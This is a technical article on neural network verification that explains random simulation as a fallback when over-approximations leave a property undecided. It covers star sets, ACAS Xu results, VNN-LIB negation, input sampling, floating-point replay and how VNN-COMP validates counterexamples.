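# Random simulation as a fallback when neural network verification is inconclusive

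## When over-approximation cannot decide, and what a random search adds

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematics to prove statements about programs. Verification aims to show that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, including those nobody thought to test. A typical claim is that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft approaches from straight ahead.

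Checking such a claim exactly takes a lot of computation, so many tools compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce and usually some it cannot. If nothing in that set is forbidden, the claim is true. If something in it is forbidden, the tool cannot tell whether the network can produce a forbidden output or the set is just too big. The obvious next step is random simulation, which draws inputs from the range, runs the network on each, and looks for one that breaks the claim.

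### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

A feedforward network computes a function f from an input vector x to an output vector y, one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. Verification research has concentrated on one such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(s) = max(0, s), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

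The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in its usual form. A property consists of an input set X and an allowed output set Y, and it holds if f(x) is in Y for every x in X. For the robustness of an image classifier, for example, X could be all images within a distance ε of a photograph, and Y all outputs in which the correct label scores highest.

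A counterexample is a concrete input in X whose output, computed by the real network, falls outside Y. Finding one disproves the property, but testing a finite number of inputs without finding one does not prove it, since X normally contains infinitely many points.

A tool can end with one of three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. In tool output, "unsat" means proved and "sat" means violated, because the specification file describes a counterexample. If no input can satisfy that description, the property holds, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's annual contest.

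A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. In the convention of Liu and colleagues, a sound but incomplete solver may print "violated" whenever its over-approximation extends outside Y, even if the property is true, so "violated" then means only "not proved". Tools with a separate verdict for this case report "unknown", which is the better label.

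The main reason to use an incomplete method is speed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. If the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a small network with 300 of them. Far fewer combinations matter in practice, and Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs altogether. Even so, complete methods can be slow enough that a quick incomplete pass is worth having.

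### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property is y ≤ T, where T is a threshold. The two diagonals of the input square cut it into four triangles, and within each triangle each ReLU is either always active or always inactive. In the right-hand triangle both are active and y = 2·x1. In the top triangle only the first is active and y = x1 + x2. In the bottom triangle only the second is active and y = x1 − x2. In the left-hand triangle neither is active and y = 0. None of these expressions exceeds 2 on the square, and y equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds exactly when T is at least 2.

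Interval arithmetic, the crudest over-approximation, tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 4. The bound of 4 is sound but loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent even though they share their inputs. To reach 4, the sum and the difference would both have to equal 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the square.

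A linear relaxation keeps the connection. Suppose the input s of a ReLU lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. On that range the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex region around it is a triangle. Its two lower sides are the lines 0 and s, and its upper side is the straight line u(s − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives

ReLU(s) ≤ s/2 + 1.

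Apply that to both terms and add:

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3, but the true answer is still 2. Three thresholds show what the two methods can do with these bounds.

| Threshold T | Is y ≤ T true? | Intervals (bound 4) | Linear relaxation (bound 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | yes | unknown | proved |
| 2.5 | yes | unknown | unknown |
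| 1.98 | no | unknown | unknown |

The tighter method helps at T = 3.5. In the other two rows, one property is true and the other is false, but both methods return the same verdict for both properties. This is the problem the fallback has to address. At T = 2.5 the relaxation reports a spurious violation, which is a forbidden output that lies in the over-approximation but that no real input produces. For example, the relaxation allows y = 3 at the input (1, 0), where the network returns 2.

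Refinement, which means repeating the over-approximation more tightly, can rescue the true property. Cut the square into quarters along the axes and relax each quarter separately. In the upper right quarter x1 + x2 cannot be negative, so its ReLU needs no relaxation. The difference x1 − x2 now lies between −1 and 1, which lowers its upper line to s/2 + 1/2. The new bound is

y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

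The lower right quarter gives the same number by symmetry, and the two left-hand quarters stay at or below 1. These bounds are just enough to prove the property for T = 2.5. The property is false for T = 1.98, so no amount of cutting will prove it, and a tool that only tests whether its over-approximation fits inside Y would keep returning unknown for as long as it ran.

### Star sets, exact and approximate

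On larger networks the same calculation needs a data structure, and the star set is one of the most widely used. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) defines a star by a centre c, a list of directions v1, …, vm and a set of linear constraints on the weights α1, …, αm. The star consists of all points c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm whose weights satisfy the constraints. Stars suit ReLU networks because the necessary operations take little computation. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the directions, and cutting the set with a plane only adds a constraint.

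The input square above is a star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both weights between −1 and 1. Computing the sum and the difference changes the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and leaves the constraints unchanged. The ReLUs come next, and the exact and approximate versions handle them differently.

The exact version splits the star in two at every ReLU whose input can take either sign. It sets that coordinate to zero on the negative part and leaves the other part unchanged. In the example, this reproduces the four triangles and the true maximum of 2, so it decides all three thresholds correctly. However, Antal and colleagues note that the number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

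The approximate version never splits. For the first ReLU it introduces a new weight α3 and uses the three sides of the triangle as constraints: α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2, and α3 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2 + 1. The second ReLU gets a weight α4 in the same way, with α1 − α2 in place of the sum. The output is now α3 + α4. Maximising it under these constraints is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly, and the maximum is 3. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) makes the same substitution for image networks, where N undecided ReLUs add N variables instead of producing up to 2ᴺ stars.

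One looser, faster set is the zonotope, a star whose weights range over a cube with no further constraints. It cannot represent the triangle, so zonotope methods put a parallelogram around the ReLU instead. On the two-input example this gives the same upper bound of 3, but it also admits outputs down to −1, although a sum of ReLUs cannot be negative. This slack accumulates in deeper networks. The "relaxed" star loosens the approximate star to save time. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact one. Anything proved with a looser set in this chain can also be proved with a tighter one.

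### What one concrete run can establish

Let R be the set of outputs the network can produce, Ω an over-approximation of R, and Y the set of outputs the property allows. Since R lies inside Ω, showing that Ω lies inside Y proves the property. If part of Ω lies outside Y, that part may include outputs in R or only outputs the network cannot produce, so the check is inconclusive. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this the "unknown dilemma" in *UR4NNV*, and address it by using a set Θ that lies inside R. If part of Θ falls outside Y, then so does part of R, and the property is false.

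A superset of the real outputs can prove a property, but refuting one usually takes a subset. A superset can refute a property only when it lies entirely outside Y. Every input in X is then a counterexample, so running the network on any one of them would also refute the property. Liang and colleagues build their subsets out of polytopes, which takes some work. The simplest subset is a single point, f(x), which takes one run of the network to compute.

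Random simulation draws x from X, computes f(x), and checks whether the result lies in Y, repeating until it finds a counterexample or the budget runs out. Suppose T = 1.98 and the search draws (0.995, 0.3). The sum is 1.295 and the difference is 0.695, so y = 1.99, which violates the property. This settles a case that neither over-approximation could decide. A draw of (0.4, −0.7) gives y = 0 + 1.1 = 1.1, which is within bounds and leaves the question open. At T = 2.5 no counterexample exists, so the question stays open no matter how many points the search draws.

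*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a MATLAB toolbox of the same name that applies this rule and verifies networks using star sets and several other representations. Its exact analysis returns "safe" or "unsafe". If an over-approximate analysis cannot prove safety, a component called the falsifier automatically simulates the network in search of a counterexample. NNV reports "unsafe" if the falsifier finds one and "unknown" if it does not. The paper's cruise-control study used a budget of 1,000 random inputs. Competition versions of NNV sample before running the analysis, according to the tool's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*.

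If a random search finds no counterexample, the verdict stays "unknown", no matter how many samples it used. This is easy to get wrong in a script. The usage example on VeriVITAL's *NNV* page returns 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe and 2 for unknown, so code that treats any nonzero result as a pass will count every unknown as a proof of safety.

### How much a search could have settled on ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, originally built as a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network's five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, the user's own ("ownship") and an intruder. Its five outputs are scores for possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

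Property 3, in the wording of *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. In that situation the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the minimum. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) lists the input set, a box in five dimensions:

- distance between 1500 and 1800
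- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06
- intruder's heading at least 3.10
- ownship speed at least 980
- intruder speed at least 960

Tran and colleagues checked this property on all 45 networks with several methods, using four processor cores. Their 2020 results show the size of the gap, although NNV's times are long out of date.

| Method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
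| Zonotope | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 s |
| Approximate star | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 s |
| Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 s |

(Readers who consult the paper should know that its prose defines SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe, while its tables use the words the other way round. The tables follow the standard usage.)

The approximate star cut the number of undecided networks from 43 to 16 and took 49 extra seconds. The exact star decided the remaining 16 but took 26 times as long as the approximate star. Its results show that only three networks violate the property, and all three are among those 16. A perfect search, one that never misses a counterexample, would therefore have settled three networks after the approximate star and left 13 undecided. After the zonotope pass, it would have settled three of 43.

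A real search would probably have come close to this ideal, because these violations seem easy to find. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that examines one linear piece of a network at a time, and it identified the networks that violate properties 3 and 4 after a single piece. The violations were also already known. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* lists property 3 as tested on every network except the three that violate it.

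The running times are less encouraging for the fallback. The exact analysis took under three seconds for each violated network. It spent about 1,163 of its 1,371 seconds, or 85 per cent, on the 13 networks whose properties were true but undecided. One network took 398 seconds, compared with less than two for the approximate star. No search could have settled those 13 cases, because they had no counterexamples.

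The results for Property 4, which concerns a slower intruder moving away, are similar. The approximate star left 13 networks unknown, and the exact star found three violations. A sound method cannot prove a false property, so those three networks must be among the 13, and a perfect search for violations would have left ten unknown.

The figure of 3 in 16 is the share of undecided properties that were false, not a success rate for random simulation. It depends on the benchmark and on how tight the over-approximation was, and it limits how many undecided properties the search can settle. If most of them are false, the same search could settle most of them, but a user cannot know this share in advance for a new set of undecided properties.

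Exact analysis can also leave instances undecided when time is limited, because completeness guarantees an answer only with unlimited time. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, ran the current version of the tool on 20 instances of property 3 with a limit of 900 seconds each. The exact star analysis proved 8, found 3 violations and ran out of time on the remaining 9. The approximate run decided two more instances. It proved 10, also reported 3 violations, and left 7 unknown, at an average of 0.69 seconds per instance.

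Better tools can now decide all 186 instances of the ACAS Xu benchmark's ten properties. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools each proved 139 instances and found the other 47 violated, with a limit of about two minutes per instance. The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation while staying inside the input set, and then tries an over-approximation without splitting. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 true instances. Of the 94 instances it left undecided, 85 were true.

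Even the best tools still cannot decide some properties of larger networks. On a set of 60 robustness properties for image classifiers, chosen partly because they had been hard to verify, the competition's winner proved 27, found counterexamples to 11 and left 22 undecided.

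## Running the search and confirming a violation

The search is a short program that spends most of its time running the network. Mistakes tend to happen when the program reads the property or reports a counterexample. If it misreads a condition, it finds counterexamples to the wrong property. An input that is saved incorrectly or only barely violates the property may no longer be a counterexample when someone else runs the network on it.

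### The procedure

1. Read the input set X and the negated property, which is the condition a counterexample must meet.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from X.
3. Run the network on the whole batch.
4. Test each input and its output against the negated property.
5. Stop at the first hit. If the budget runs out before any hit, report unknown.
6. Save the input that produced the hit, at full precision.
7. Load the saved input and replay it in a reference runtime, a fixed installation of the software that executes the network. If it still breaks the property, report violated. Otherwise log the failure and return to step 2.

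In pseudocode:

```
read network f, input set X, condition violates(x, y)
log files, versions, hardware, seed, batch size
n = 0
while n < budget:
    B = draw(X, min(batch_size, budget - n))
    Y = f(B)
    n = n + size(B)
    for each x in B with its output y in Y:
        if violates(x, y):
            save x to file
            z = load file
            if z is in X and violates(z, f_reference(z)):
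                return VIOLATED, z, n
            log "replay failed", z
return UNKNOWN, n
```

The program never returns "proved". It returns the number of samples, n, with either verdict, because a search that finds no violation is hard to interpret without knowing how many samples it used. The right number of samples depends on how rare violations are.

If the earlier over-approximation is still available, the sampled outputs can be checked against it with almost no extra computation, since all of them must lie inside it. In the two-input example, linear relaxation gave y ≤ 3. An output of 3.2 would mean that the relaxation has a bug or that the two programs are running different networks, perhaps because one of them rescales its inputs. ACT, a verification framework from the University of New South Wales, uses this comparison to detect unsound verifiers, according to its developers' entry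 in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

### Reading the negated property

Most verification tools read the network from an ONNX file, the field's standard exchange format, and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the property format a formal grammar and meaning. Version 1.0 had neither, and different tools accepted incompatible variants of it. After a line with the version number, the two-input example with T = 1.98 looks like this:

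```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1]  1.0))
(assert (>  Y[0,0]  1.98))
```

The first four assertions describe the input square, and the last negates y ≤ 1.98. An input that satisfies all five is a counterexample.

Using ≥ instead of > in the last line can change the result. With T = 2, the network's true maximum, y > 2 has no solution and the property holds. With y ≥ 2, every point on the edge x1 = 1 is a counterexample.

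Properties with several clauses need more care, because negation swaps "and" with "or". Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so a counterexample must give it a score less than or equal to those of all four alternatives. A script that joins these four conditions with "or" also reports outputs where "clear of conflict" meets the condition for only some of the alternatives, which the property allows. For robustness, the correct label must beat every other label, so a counterexample needs only one label that beats it, and "or" is correct.

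It helps to compute a margin as well as a yes or no. Each condition is written as a quantity that must be positive, or at least not negative. The margin is the smallest of these quantities when the conditions are joined by "and", and the largest when they are joined by "or". If "clear of conflict" scores 0.20 and the four alternatives score 0.50, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.25, the differences are 0.30, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.05, so the input violates property 3 with a margin of 0.05. A negative margin measures how far the sample was from a violation. When a search finds no violation, the largest margin in the log shows how close it came. When a batch contains several hits, the largest margin identifies the one that a replay is most likely to confirm.

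Some specifications attach different output conditions to different parts of the input set. One example is "x is between 0 and 1 and y > 5, or x is between 2 and 3 and y > 1". An output of 2 is a violation at x = 2.5 but not at x = 0.5. A program that merges the two input ranges and then tests the output against either condition will report false hits. The pseudocode therefore passes both x and y to `violates`, which evaluates the whole formula.

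The word "float32" in the declaration also specifies that the network computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits. Many solvers instead treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and version 1.0 gave users no way to specify which they wanted. Version 2.0 has a separate type, "real", with which users explicitly allow the solver to use real numbers and accept that rounding may make the result unsound. Random simulation always runs in finite precision, so its results apply most directly to networks declared as float32.

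### Drawing from boxes

Most input sets are boxes, with a lower bound l and an upper bound h for each input. To draw uniformly from a box, take an independent random number r between 0 and 1 for each input and set

x = l + r·(h − l).

An input with l = h always gets the same value, so fixed inputs need no special treatment here. But a program that draws from a larger box and discards points outside X will practically never hit a fixed value, and one that rescales each input by its width will divide by zero. Fixed inputs are common in practice. In the cruise-control study by Tran and colleagues, both cars start with zero acceleration, and only their positions and speeds vary.

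To sample uniformly from a union of boxes, the search can choose a box with probability proportional to its volume and then draw a point uniformly inside it. If boxes overlap, this draws too often from the overlap, since a point in k boxes has k chances of selection. Keeping such a point with probability 1/k restores uniformity. Volumes can also be too small for the computer to store. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and if each can vary over a range of 0.03, the volume is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁷⁸, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding the logarithms of the widths instead of multiplying the widths avoids this.

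Allocating samples in proportion to volume can leave small boxes almost untested. If one box has volume 1 and another 0.001, a budget of 1,000 samples puts about one in the smaller box. When each box represents a separate situation that matters, it makes more sense to give each an equal share of the budget. Equal shares also work for boxes with different fixed inputs, whose volumes are all zero. The samples are then no longer uniform over the union of the boxes, but any violation found is just as valid.

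### Drawing from a star set

In the convex stars that most tools use, the weights α satisfy linear inequalities, which Liu and colleagues write as Cα ≤ d. The natural approach is to draw weights that satisfy these inequalities and compute the point c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm.

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to draw weight vectors from a star. It solves two linear programs per weight to find the weight's smallest and largest values, draws uniformly from the resulting box, and discards any draw that breaks a constraint. The remaining draws are exactly uniform. The method also works for stars with nonlinear constraints, provided the weights are bounded. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) defines the constraint as any function that returns true or false for a vector of weights, and rejection sampling only has to evaluate that function.

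The drawback is that the program discards most of its draws when there are many weights. If m non-negative weights must sum to at most 1, the allowed region fills 1/m! of the unit cube. The program keeps half its draws with two weights, one in 120 with five, and one in 3,628,800 with ten.

Hit-and-run sampling avoids this by moving around inside the allowed region. It starts from a point strictly inside, which a linear program can find, and repeats three operations:

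1. Pick a random direction u, with all directions equally likely.
2. Find how far the line α + t·u stays inside the region. For each row Ci of C, the inequality Ci·(α + t·u) ≤ di puts an upper limit on t if Ci·u is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. The tightest limits are the ends of the segment.
3. Draw t uniformly between the two ends and move there.

For example, suppose two non-negative weights must sum to at most 1, the current point is (0.2, 0.3) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The first weight stays non-negative for t ≥ −0.333, the second for t ≥ −0.375, and the sum stays at most 1 for t ≤ 0.357. The segment therefore runs from t = −0.333 to t = 0.357. Drawing t = 0.1 gives the new point (0.26, 0.38).

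Every point satisfies the constraints, and the distribution approaches uniform as the number of moves grows. But consecutive points are close together, so one usually discards the first points and then keeps only every k-th one. Equality constraints have to be removed first by expressing some weights in terms of others, because a move in a random direction would immediately leave the allowed plane.

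Uniform weights give uniform inputs if no direction is a combination of the others, because the step from weights to inputs then stretches all small volumes by the same factor. A star made from a box meets this condition, with one direction per input variable. If the directions are redundant, several sets of weights lead to the same input, and the inputs may not be uniform because some come from more sets of weights than others.

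The effect appears in a one-dimensional star with x = α1 + α2, where both weights lie between 0 and 1 and x runs from 0 to 2. If the weights are sampled uniformly, x exceeds 1.9 only when both are close to 1, which happens with probability 0.005. If x itself were sampled uniformly, the probability would be 0.05. When the violations lie above 1.9, sampling the weights therefore takes about ten times as many samples as sampling x uniformly. Redundant directions arise when an image can vary by a shift in overall brightness and by separate noise on each pixel, which gives one more direction than there are pixels.

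Running hit-and-run on x instead of α gives uniform inputs from such a star. Each move is then along a line x + t·u, and is slower because it takes two linear programs to find the smallest and largest t at which some permitted weights still produce the point. A search doesn't need uniform samples, since any violating input is a counterexample however it was drawn. But the violation rate p depends on the chosen distribution, so an estimate of p or a bound on it will be wrong if the samples don't follow the distribution the user assumed.

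The star must also be the original input set. Verification tools build further stars as they propagate this set through the network, and starting a simulation from a point in an approximate star could make a spurious violation look real.

### Seeds, logs and saved inputs

A pseudorandom generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so logging the seed makes the search repeatable. Parallel workers need different seeds, because two workers with the same seed draw the same inputs. If each draws 1,000 samples, the log counts 2,000 even though the search tested only 1,000 different inputs. Logging the seed does not replace saving the input itself, since a new version of the generator or a different batch size can change the sequence.

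The log should also identify the exact network and property files, the runtime, the hardware and the batch size. Roy and colleagues stress recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which practitioners sometimes leave out. The meaning of a network file depends on the ONNX version used to interpret it.

Rounding the inputs when logging a counterexample can hide the violation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of S-shaped "sigmoid" functions that take more computation. SoftSign never decreases as x grows in real arithmetic, but in float32 it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, which violates that property. A log that prints seven significant digits would record both inputs as 15.00000, and replaying them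 would not reproduce the violation. Nine significant decimal digits are enough to recover any float32 number exactly, and 17 are enough for double precision. Saving the raw bytes also works.

The program needs a separate rule for outputs that are NaN ("not a number"), which overflow or division by zero can produce. Any ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN output counts as a violation if the program tests "not (y ≤ T)" but not if it tests y > T. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI accelerators, found that platforms also differ in how their operators handle exceptional values such as NaN. The program should log these values separately, because they indicate a fault that the property may not cover.

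### Why a hit can fail on replay

A replay has to establish that the input belongs to X and that its output breaks the property. Rounding can upset either.

The input may leave X when the program converts it to the network's number format. Suppose an upper bound is 0.1, which float32 cannot represent exactly. The nearest float32 number is about 0.1000000015, which lies outside the set, and the next one down is about 0.0999999940. A search that finds a violation at this bound in double precision may therefore pass the network an input that the property does not cover. The search can avoid this by rounding lower bounds up and upper bounds down, then checking membership again after the conversion. If an input is fixed at 0.1, no float32 value matches it exactly, so the search has to use the number the checker obtains when it reads "0.1" from the file.

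In the two-input example with x1 = 0.99, x2 = 0 and T = 1.98, the result of the output test depends on rounding. The nearest float32 number to 0.99 is about 0.9900000095, and the network doubles it to give y, about 1.9800000191. A program that compares y with 1.98 in double precision reports a violation. But y is also the nearest float32 number to 1.98, so a program that first rounds the threshold to float32 finds that y equals T and reports no violation. Neither program makes an arithmetic error, but their thresholds differ by about 0.00000002.

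The order of operations can also change the result. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision. Above 2⁵³ the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, and the same happens when the second 1 is added. Adding the two ones first gives the correct answer, 2⁵³ + 2. A neural network adds long lists of products in every layer, and different processors and software libraries split those lists in different ways.

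The resulting differences are usually tiny but can change a classification. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, show an image of clothing that two Intel processors label "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011. An AMD processor running the same network labels it "Coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996. On a second image, the processors also disagree in the eighth decimal place, but the confidence is about 0.987 and the label stays the same. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern for medical images, where numerical differences do no harm when the margin is large and become visible when they change the leading class.

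Schlögl and colleagues tested 75 platforms and traced most of the deviations to two causes. On ordinary processors, the main cause was instructions that handle several numbers at once. On graphics processors (GPUs), it was the convolution algorithm the software chose while running. Sometimes even a single platform gave different results for the same input. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, one operator produced three different outputs over 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware.

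Batching can have a similar effect. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that language models' answers changed with batch size, number format, and the number and type of GPUs. The search runs inputs in large batches for speed, whereas a checker normally replays one input alone, so a borderline violation can fail to reproduce even on the same machine.

An attacker can exploit these differences. The research institute BIFOLD describes "Chimera examples", inputs crafted so that one network classifies the same picture as a cat with Intel's mathematics library and as a dog with Nvidia's. Szász describes triggers hidden in the network that detect the number format or the order of summation and switch on harmful behaviour only in certain environments. A verifier may then prove a property that the deployed network violates. A large margin in one runtime is good evidence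 that an ordinary network will give the same result in another, but it offers no protection against a network with such triggers.

It is therefore worth replaying the violation twice, once in the reference runtime so that others can reproduce the result, and once on the runtime and hardware of the deployed system to check whether the violation occurs there. If the two disagree, the record should name the environment in which the property fails. The ONNX file cannot settle the disagreement because, as Manino and colleagues point out, it leaves out many details of the implementation. Users also cannot yet rely on software verifiers to prove the property for the actual code. When Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools returned on average 11 per cent correct verdicts and 3 per cent incorrect ones.

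When a sample violates the property by only a small margin, an input nearby often violates it by more. Sampling around the first input may find one, and the larger margin makes the violation much easier to confirm. The earlier counterexample (0.995, 0.3) gives y = 1.99 against T = 1.98, and this margin of 0.01 is far larger than any rounding error in that network.

### How the verification competition checks counterexamples

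Tools in the annual competition VNN-COMP sometimes contradict each other, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. When one tool reports "proved" and another reports "violated", the rules require the second to supply a counterexample that works.

Tools were originally supposed to supply both the input and the output. In the 2024 contest, some tools left the output out or gave one that differed from the result of ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers used for checking. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that they discarded all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. Any replay should also recompute the output, because a saved output can help diagnose a failure but cannot confirm a violation.

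In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found that some inputs broke the property on the hardware where a tool had found them but not on the hardware used for checking. They had not noticed this problem in earlier contests. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if the replay broke the specification exactly, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) noted that the choice affected only fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

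The tolerance had a larger effect on individual verdicts. These are the five tools whose results changed in the main track:

| Tool | Proofs credited, no tolerance | Proofs credited, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
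| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |

The number of violations credited to each tool stayed the same, but 433 "proved" verdicts became errors, 382 of them from SobolBox. SobolBox is a falsification tool that reports "proved" when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, which is not a proof. Many of those 382 properties may well have been false, in which case the strict rule had let wrong answers through. That explanation fits PyRAT less well, since its developers describe it as sound even for floating-point arithmetic. Its two lost proofs could come from a bug, or the tolerance could have changed the properties that PyRAT had correctly proved.

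The 2026 rules try to deal with both possibilities. Ladner and colleagues set out three changes.

The rule allows no tolerance on the input, because enlarging the input set changes the problem. In the two-input example, the property y ≤ 2 is true, but a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would admit x1 = 1.0001, where y = 2.0002. One tool could then correctly prove the property on the original set while another reported a violation that exists only in the enlarged set. The rule is reasonable because a search can always keep its inputs inside the original set.

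The organisers replay every input on a CPU with fixed software versions: Python 3.12, ONNX 1.21.0 and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. This makes the outcome reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that validity still depends on the implementation. Some variation remains because the replay uses the CPU of whichever machine type the team chose, and Schlögl and colleagues found that results differ between CPUs.

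If the input is inside the set but the output meets the violation condition only with a tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴, the organisers label the result "correct with tolerance". The tool still gets full points, because a mathematically valid counterexample near the boundary can produce a slightly different output in the reference runtime. But the organisers do not use such a counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

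The two-input example shows why that last restriction is necessary. The property y ≤ 2 is true, and the input (1, 0.3) gives an output of 2, the largest value the property allows. This input satisfies the property but still counts as a violation within the tolerance. Without the restriction, it could overrule a correct proof.

Someone checking a network outside the competition has no points to award and needs a verdict. The classes translate as follows:

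| Saved input in X? | Output in the reference runtime | 2026 competition | Verdict for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | breaks the property exactly | correct | violated |
| yes | breaks it only within 10⁻⁴ | correct with tolerance | unknown, search nearby |
| yes | does not break it | incorrect | unknown, look for a bug |
| no | irrelevant | incorrect | unknown, look for a bug |

The 10⁻⁴ figure is a convention for a contest with many kinds of network. Because it is an absolute difference, it is negligible for outputs in the thousands but large for outputs that differ only in the fifth decimal place. A user with one network can choose a better figure by running a few hundred ordinary inputs in several runtimes and measuring how much the outputs vary.

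### Agate's 955 incorrect results

In the 2026 competition, the last steps went wrong for Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver. It combined the network and the property into a single model, then ran an adversarial attack and a simple proof method in parallel. In the main track, the organisers credited it with 254 proofs and no violations, and recorded 955 results as "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The next highest count was 94. A correct result adds ten points and an incorrect one subtracts 150, so Agate finished with a score of zero.

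Shriver attributes part of this to a last-minute bug in the counterexample post-processor that invalidated its witnesses, the inputs a tool submits as evidence of violations. The heading also covers missing counterexamples, so it would be wrong to attribute all 955 to the bug. Still, the search may have been finding real violations that the program then corrupted before submitting them, in which case more sampling would not have helped.

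A program that tests its hits only in memory cannot catch this kind of fault. The check has to load the finished file as the recipient will read it and run the original network, not a transformed version used in the search. The pseudocode therefore saves x, reloads it as z, and tests only z. If Agate had replayed its files this way and returned "unknown" whenever the replay failed, it would have avoided the penalty for each invalid witness.

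A few cases with known answers make a good regression test. The two-input network should yield a confirmed violation at (0.995, 0.3) with T = 1.98 and should never yield one with T = 2. For larger tests, the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas as networks. Any assignment of zeros and ones that satisfies a formula is a counterexample for its network, and float32 represents those values exactly. A developer can therefore use such an assignment to test the saving and replay steps without running a search. Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended Agate's tests to catch similar ones.

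## How likely random samples are to hit a violation

When a property is false, the chance that random simulation disproves it depends on the number of samples, N, and the violation rate, p, which is the probability that a single sample is a counterexample.

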